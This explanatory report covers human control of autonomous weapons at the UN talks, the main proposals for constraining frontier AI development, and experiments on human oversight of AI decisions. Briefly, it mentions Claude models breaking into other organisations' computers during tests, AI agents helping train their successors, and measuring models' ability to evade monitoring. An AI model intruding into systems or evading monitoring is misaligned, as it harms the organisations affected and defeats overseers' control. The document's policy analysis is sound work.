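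The philosopher Scott Robbins points out that a machine could satisfy the tracking condition with nobody involved in a particular decision. A future drone that recognised schools, ambulances and surrendering crews as reliably as a careful officer would respond to the right reasons even if no person was involved during the flight. The tracing condition would still require somebody to understand the drone, but they could gain that understanding before take-off. Campaigners who want a person to decide on each use of force would hardly call this control, so a law based on the philosophers' account might permit weapons they want to ban.

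Robbins also identified three possible readings of "meaningful" in the phrase "meaningful human control." It could describe the human, who must be trained and fit for the task. It could describe the control, which is worth little if the person lacks the time or information to use it. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, need 8 to 15 seconds on average to work out what is happening after the car signals them to take over. Or it could refer to what is meaningful in life, such as deciding what counts as good, which people may not want to hand to machines.

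In the phrase "human control", "human" could mean a human-like way of deciding or an actual person, who might be the designer, the operator, someone affected by the system or a member of the government. The control could be over the training data, the system's output or whether society allows such machines in a given area of life. Robbins thinks the weapons debate has mostly focused on one combination, the operator's control over what the machine does. A government that forbids radar-hunting drones near cities has a different kind of control. The people living where a drone flies have no control over it.

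Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted something that engineers could use, since critics had complained that meaningful human control was badly defined and gave no guidance on design. Through structured brainstorming, they arrived at four properties, which they illustrated with automated cars and hiring software. They are easy to apply to the drone:

- **Moral limits on where it operates.** Designers specify where a system ought to work as well as where it can. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't what it ought to do. The drone can find radars in a city, but perhaps it shouldn't look for them there.
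- **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI need pictures of the situation that fit together. A commander thinks of "enemy air defences", while the drone has only a list of frequencies.
- **Responsibility that matches ability and authority.** A junior officer who cannot recall the drone should not take the whole blame for what it hits.
- **Links between the machine's actions and people's.** For each strike, the army can identify a person who authorised it and knew they were responsible.

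These properties help show where a design is weak, but they don't establish how much weakness is acceptable. An army could document all four and still set the limits wherever it liked, so someone outside the army would have to set them, including the minimum distance from a city.

### Judgment, control and the order of the words

The United States has preferred a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. American officials have explained that judgment over the use of force is not the same as control over the weapon. A commander who studies the map, the law and the drone's test results before launching it has exercised judgment even if the radio link fails a minute later. The appropriate level also varies, so a gun that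 defends a ship against missiles may need much less human involvement than a drone over a town.

The chair's draft combined the two ideas as "human judgement and control". Few people were completely satisfied with this, and before the final round of expert talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead. The new order could change the meaning, because "human" applies to both nouns in the first version but may apply only to judgment in the second.

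Israel welcomed the change because some readers had taken the old wording to require continuous human control while a weapon operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Software that keeps the drone in its area would presumably be another. Greece preferred the original wording but could accept the new version because the text still made clear that people exercised the control. Human Rights Watch's statement to the talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), strongly recommended putting "human" before both words.

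One proposed edit would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Air defence systems may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has long pressed for a treaty, did not ask for constant supervision either. It said the laws of war require people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

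Each wording would permit something different, although much depends on who interprets it.

| Wording | Where it comes from | May the army launch the radar-hunting drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Article 36, later the Red Cross | Only within limits tight enough for the commander to foresee what it will hit |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US directive | Yes, if the commander has properly considered the attack before launch |
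| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | UN draft, December 2025 | Yes, preferably with limits on area, time and number of strikes, and a way to disable it |
| Control and human judgment | UN talks, September 2026 | Yes, and some of the control may be indirect or automatic |
| Capacity to give effect to judgment throughout | Proposed edit, September 2026 | Only if someone can still call it off |

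The states also disagreed about whether the list of measures was compulsory. Canada saw the measures as options that depend on the context. The Red Cross considered them a minimum and warned that making them optional would make them meaningless. It noted that they were already general, with no maximum area or duration. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into choices. This disagreement might affect a commander more than the one about word order, because if the measures are optional, the army can leave the drone circling until its fuel runs out.

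### What the talks produced

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for China's Xinhua news agency, summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation of the last day. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats got the group to delete requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that states take ethics into account, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. The UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's directive, which President Trump had ordered the department to update in June.

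The phrase stayed in the report. When presenting the report the following week, the chair said it required control and human judgment, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a planning meeting. The United States praised the passages on control as a critical advance. Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

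According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that it understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control. If Turkey is right, the phrase adds nothing to what armies already have to do.

The CCW's review conference met in November to decide the next step. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions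 and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The experts therefore have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and again called for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

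Even a binding version of the draft might miss some military uses of AI. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. A chatbot that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon under the draft if a person then orders the strike. One officer working all 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each target. A large staff could have taken longer, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone was just pressing a button. But Article 36 worried about that situation in 2013, and the draft's sentence on nominal human input might have helped to cover it.

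### Whether vagueness helped

Vague wording may have kept the talks going. States that disagree about almost everything else could all support human control because none had to say in advance which weapons it would give up. If the first meeting in 2014 had begun with a limit on flying time, several military powers might not have come back. Support for going further also grew once there was a text to discuss. In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 such states. In November it counted 98 under a looser test, which included any state that supported a binding instrument or was open to one.

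The same record can be read as twelve years of avoidance. Governments repeatedly endorsed human control while the duties attached to it got weaker. The ban on weapons without enough control became a statement that control was needed, and then some of the measures explaining what control meant disappeared. A government that wanted no limits could support the phrase in public and remove the duties attached to it in a closed meeting. A clear rule, such as a requirement that a person check every target chosen by AI, would have been more embarrassing to reject.

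Both accounts seem partly right, but vagueness probably wasn't the main reason for the failure. On the last night Russia objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions", neither of which is vague. The United States and Russia also removed the most specific parts of the September text, so they would probably have removed a better definition of control too.

Other weapons treaties support this view, with some complications. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. That rule was precise, but few armies had invested much in such lasers, whereas autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions concluded separate treaties outside the CCW in 1997 and 2008. These are also precise and bind most of the world's countries, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several European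 states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A clear definition can therefore produce binding law, but only among countries willing to accept it.

### What carries over to AI development

Russia accepts human control of weapons on the condition that each state can choose its own method, and it could accept Burnham's principle on the same terms. Negotiators on AI would therefore learn more by circulating a list of specific duties early and seeing which governments try to remove them than by asking governments to endorse the principle.

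Some of the measures in the weapons draft would also make sense for AI developers. The rule that a weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention has a counterpart for AI agents that help train their successors. The requirement that people be able to deactivate the weapon resembles a duty to be able to halt a training run. Inspectors could test compliance with either rule.

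The tracing condition also applies to advanced AI development, but developers would find it much harder to meet. An engineer can print the drone's list of signals and explain it to a commander, but nobody can explain a frontier model's parameters that way, so no one at the company may have the technical understanding the condition requires. A regulator could demand more research before the next model, or accept a lower standard of understanding and rely on tests.

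Weapons differ from AI development most in having a moment of use, when a commander decides to launch. Courts can examine what the commander knew at that moment and whether they should have waited. The EU's rules on human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act rely on a similar moment, such as when a recruiter accepts or rejects a system's ranking of candidates. AI development has no equivalent. Over many months, a board approves a budget, engineers choose data and rewards, testers decide which results are worrying, and managers let staff use the model before customers do. Each of them may have meaningful control over their own step, but nobody controls what the finished model will be able to do. If the model later helps someone attack a hospital, there may be no single decision that was clearly wrong.

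The weapons draft covers a weapon's whole life, including its design, and would have states review new weapons before using them. In such a review, lawyers can ask whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the laws of war already require attackers to do so. But a general-purpose model may draft letters in one place and write malicious software in another, and no comparable body of law covers everything it might do. Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate also don't transfer well to such models, least of all to those whose parameters anyone can download.

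AI development is in one respect easier to regulate than autonomous weapons, because private companies build most frontier models. The governments that negotiate about autonomous weapons also own them, and they are reluctant to limit their own armies. A country where a company trains its models could impose rules on that company without Russia's agreement. An international agreement would be harder to reach. Burnham hopes to conclude the Manchester Compact at the G20, which also works by consensus and includes both the United States and Russia.

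## Ways to constrain AI development and what each one measures

A government that constrains AI development would ideally stop dangerous models and leave harmless ones alone. But officials can't tell how dangerous a model is by looking at its parameters, and before training there are no parameters to look at. Most rules therefore rely on a proxy, a quantity that officials can measure in place of danger. A speed limit works the same way, since police can measure a car's speed but not how likely its driver is to kill someone.

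| Constraint | What it controls | What the rule attaches to | How to check | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Development | Operations used in training | Chip counts, company logs | Efficient models stay below the line |
| Export controls | Development abroad | A chip's performance and destination | Customs records, inspections | Smuggling, rented chips |
| Licensing | Development | Training or releasing a model | Whether a licence exists | Nobody is sure what a safe model must pass |
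| Liability | Development and use, indirectly | Harm and fault | Evidence in court | The company can't pay |
| Mandatory wait | Development | Using a new model for AI research | Access logs, evaluators inside the company | Many small upgrades |
| Capability limit | Development | A test score | Outside testing | The score leaves out some abilities |
| Prohibition | Development, for society's sake | Building a certain kind of AI | Whatever proxy the ban uses | The proxy picks out the wrong systems |

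### Counting operations

The main AI laws measure computation. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, as does the U.S. Senate bill.

Engineers can estimate the number before a run starts. For a network that uses all its parameters at every step, the usual rule of thumb is:

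operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will occupy 100,000 chips for about five weeks. A run of that size would be difficult to hide from whoever supplies the chips and the electricity.

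But developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets them reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, developers could match the model in the example with less and less:

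| Months later | Operations for the same capability | California's line (10²⁶) | EU line (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 8 | 6 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 16 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 24 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 32 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

After 32 months, about 7,000 chips could finish the run in a month, and many more organisations have 7,000 chips than 100,000.

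A law that defines frontier models by training compute may not cover some of the most capable models in the world. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still qualify as frontier models under its law.

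A developer can also get more out of a small model by letting it compute for longer when people use it. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token. If the large model in the example answers a difficult question in 1,000 tokens, it uses 10¹⁵ operations. Suppose a smaller model has 100 billion parameters and took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than either threshold. If it can reach an equally good answer by reasoning for 100,000 tokens, it will use 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, twenty times as many. The extra computation makes each answer more expensive but doesn't count towards either threshold. This won't work for every task, since some questions need knowledge that the smaller model never learnt.

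Thresholds still have advantages, because a company knows in advance whether it will cross one and an official can check without understanding the model. They work much better as a filter for choosing which models to examine closely than as the only limit on what companies may build. The EU uses its threshold roughly as a filter, since the Commission can add models below it and developers can argue that a model above it is harmless.

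### Controlling where chips go

Export controls also restrict computation, but they apply to hardware instead of training runs. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under one test in the 2023 rules, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it was processing. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip, scored about 16,000. Its H20, designed for the Chinese market, scored about 2,400 but had a lot of fast memory, so it was good at running finished models. The score measured what mattered most for training, while more of the gains in capability were coming from the computation used to run models after training.

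These controls give the American government some power over what Chinese companies can build, but none over what American companies build. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but they can't see who later buys the chips or rents them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

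The government can also apply export law to models. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. For the companies, this was similar to needing a licence.

### Permission beforehand and payment afterwards

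Under a licensing system, a developer would need approval before it trained or released a model. Inspectors can easily check whether a company has a licence, but deciding who should get one is much harder. Aviation regulators know a great deal about why aircraft crash, but there is no agreed set of tests for whether an AI model is safe. An agency could approve a dangerous model that did well in testing, or refuse a safe one because its developer couldn't prove its safety.

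*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with some features of licensing. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block models. He expects the judgments to be disputed even with such a process, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers this to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

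In September 2026, the White House and six AI companies agreed to a much weaker measure, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

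Liability applies after a model harms someone. The victim can sue if the developer failed to take reasonable care. The court doesn't need a threshold, and the company has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Liability suits harms that are fairly small and easy to trace, such as the Air Canada chatbot's false promise.

Liability works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on precautions as the risk would justify. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, if any insurer would offer it.

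Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doesn't think liability is enough, but doesn't want regulation to replace it. Under Amodei's plan, a company that complied with an AI law could still be sued, and American states could go further than the federal government.

### Waiting between generations

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for this, but they set no limit for companies to follow. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures and points out that the letter calls for preparation, not an immediate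 slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and said that companies must slow down. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, Amodei thought, researchers had plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

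To slow development, the November plan would make a company that develops a significantly more capable model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement but allow the more ordinary help that companies already get from AI.

Lifland estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, though the uncertainty is large. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. These delays are modest partly because people continue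 their research during a wait, with help from the previous model.

The phrase "significantly greater" is the weakest part of the rule, because a company might improve its model slightly every week, so that no single update was significant but the model after twenty updates was far better than the original. Lifland assumed that every small improvement would trigger a wait, so the real rule would probably achieve less. Regulators could catch gradual improvement by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. They would also need to know which models a company's research agents were using. Evaluators inside the company could check this from access logs.

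Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap would cover experiments and research agents as well as large training runs, so companies couldn't avoid it by making each model smaller. But a company may use the same chips for research one day and to serve customers the next, and inspectors would have to distinguish the two uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, which would at least give inspectors a figure to check.

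Amodei and Lifland disagree most about whether to stop AI development altogether. Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate an international deal.

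### Limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on the models themselves. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a commentary with the same title. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

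Altman and Brockman would limit AI development to preserve both control of systems and societal control. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that limits on AI development could be set using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training.

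Suppose a model reads a text of three tokens, and before each one it estimates how likely every possible token is. It gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To calculate its perplexity:

1. Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64.
2. Take the cube root, because there are three tokens: 1/4.
3. Turn the fraction upside down: 4.

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and a lower loss is better. The losses for these two models are about 1.39 and 0.69.

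OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

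There might not be much time to agree on one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software splits the file into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 120, the loss per token is 0.75, and that model looks much more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026) warned in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's.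 OpenAI staff replied that the figures were easy to adjust, presumably by a method such as dividing the total loss by the number of characters. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a fair comparison would need a shared text that none of them had used in training, probably held by an outside party.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised a deeper objection on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses and welcomed Pachocki's, but pointed out that loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write software and solve problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index:

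| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If regulators had banned any model with a loss below 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and that companies could change their scores by adjusting how they train or test their models. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post thought a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely affecting its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

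Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to turn into a single limit. If two measures rose and the third fell, somebody would have to decide which mattered most. Kaplan also wants evaluators inside the companies, while the OpenAI proposals name no outside verifier. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders could more easily rely on such pauses if someone independent could confirm them.

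### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

The second condition sets this proposal apart from the companies'. A developer might satisfy Altman and Brockman by demonstrating good safeguards, but safety tests don't measure whether the public wants superintelligence. The signatories would let people refuse it even if it worked as its makers intended.

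To enforce the ban, officials would need to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. The statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, and a company can't know whether a model will do this until the model has been trained. Officials would therefore have to ban something measurable that comes earlier, such as very large training runs, and the ban would have the same gaps as that measure. *Chapter 8* (Aguirre, 2025), part of a longer essay on keeping AI under human control, proposes preventing even artificial general intelligence, partly by capping the computation used to train and run AI.

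Knowing when to end a ban would be difficult too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to hold back AI development from the ability to judge how risky it is. He treats both as necessary for safety, along with progress in safety research. A government that could stop development but not judge the risk well could end a ban too early or keep it for decades unnecessarily.

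### Technology, company or use

Scholars disagree about what these approaches should attach duties to. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubted that technology is a good regulatory target. The usual reasons to regulate, such as protecting health or preventing unfair trade, apply whatever tools people use. Fraudulent emails, for example, are equally harmful whether someone writes them with or without AI. A law about a particular technology can also go out of date as the technology changes. Bennett Moses thought lawmakers should instead ask where new possibilities have left existing law unclear, obsolete or badly aimed.

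The best reply is that some things are dangerous before anyone decides how to use them. Governments control plutonium and smallpox samples without waiting to see what their owners do with them. A model that could help almost anyone make a biological weapon would be dangerous in the same way, particularly if its developer had published the parameters. But lawmakers must still define which models are dangerous, and Schuett's requirements for a good legal definition are hard to meet.

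In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies. Duties might begin when a company's annual spending on AI research passed a threshold such as $1 billion, regardless of how much compute its models used. The rules would cover such a company even if it trained excellent models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They would also suit risks that come from a company's general conduct, such as poor security or reckless internal use of AI.

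However, spending is a proxy too. A company could build a dangerous model without reaching the limit if training gets cheaper or if it spreads its research among contractors. Someone who downloads a published model and removes its safeguards might spend only a few thousand dollars. Lawmakers can combine the two targets, as California did by imposing extra duties on frontier developers with high revenue. Ball now works at OpenAI, as head of strategic futures according to *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would certainly cover OpenAI.

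The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would focus on constraining how AI is used. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They think this will give hospitals, banks and courts many chances to prevent harm. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from damage, over restricting powerful models to a few organisations. They expect such restrictions to fail as training gets cheaper, and to concentrate power in the meantime.

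But some dangers arise before any customer uses a model. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests. A hospital regulator would have no reason to look at AI agents that help a developer build its next model, and if those agents speed up research enough, society may have less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Internal research could also be regulated as a use. Amodei's waiting period would do this by letting a company build a better model immediately but making it wait before using that model for research.

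David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Complying with a complicated rule might cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million, so the rule could protect the larger company from competition. Exempting small companies reduces this problem, but it also exempts any that build something dangerous.

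In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and supports regulation. But Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow down. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the details, though it doesn't show that slowing down would be wrong. The effect on competition depends on the rule. Setting the same capability limit for every company would let rivals catch up while the leader waited, whereas basing limits on each company's present computing capacity would preserve the leader's advantage.

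Giving the power to governments creates a different concentration of power. An official who can block any training run could use that authority to punish a company for its politics or to favour a friend's company. Published criteria and a right to appeal would make such abuse harder, but they would also slow the regulator down, which could matter if a dangerous model was already in training.

### One country's companies

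A government can control its own companies' development without controlling development worldwide. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and the US government stops all frontier training for two years. If Chinese developers continue at the same speed, they will catch up after eight months, and the pace of the frontier will depend on the Chinese government for the remaining sixteen. Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown needed for safety. Companies face a similar problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among AI developers that progress may need to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

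Governments have some influence beyond their borders. The EU can apply its rules to an American model sold in Europe, but the company can keep the model out of Europe and still use it for research in California. A few countries, including the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so together they could slow development elsewhere for a while. That influence will shrink as other countries build their own chips or need fewer of them.

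International agreements have so far required little. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a signatory could keep its promises and still train any model it liked. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, signed even though their government, the United States, did not. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

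Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can bring governments together but can't make them accept a limit, and the Manchester Compact will face the same difficulty. Amodei's own plan leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until its third step, and then only as far as possible, because each side would need to verify that the other was complying. The United States and China have taken the smaller step of agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help one government warn the other about a runaway model, but it wouldn't stop either from training more models.

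## Whether people overseeing AI development can exercise control

The power to stop an AI system or a training run achieves little if the person who holds it doesn't notice a problem or doesn't act on it. Many laws rely on human oversight without much evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that relied on people to supervise government software. Green argued that people mostly could not do this job, because they followed the software's bad advice and overrode its good advice. The policies also made it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software, since someone was officially responsible for catching its mistakes.

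Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public decided whether to allow it. Researchers have since run larger experiments, some on the kind of work that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers.

### Experiments on people who check AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. In one, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they borrowed 100 units of money, saw it grow to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

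In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done. The researchers divided the professionals at random into three groups:

- 460 decided alone.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

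The researchers told the third group, which used the generic AI, that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its advice as much as the second group followed the fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A small influence can still matter over many decisions. If an AI recommends the man in 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and people reject 45% of its recommendations, 550 men and 450 women get the job.

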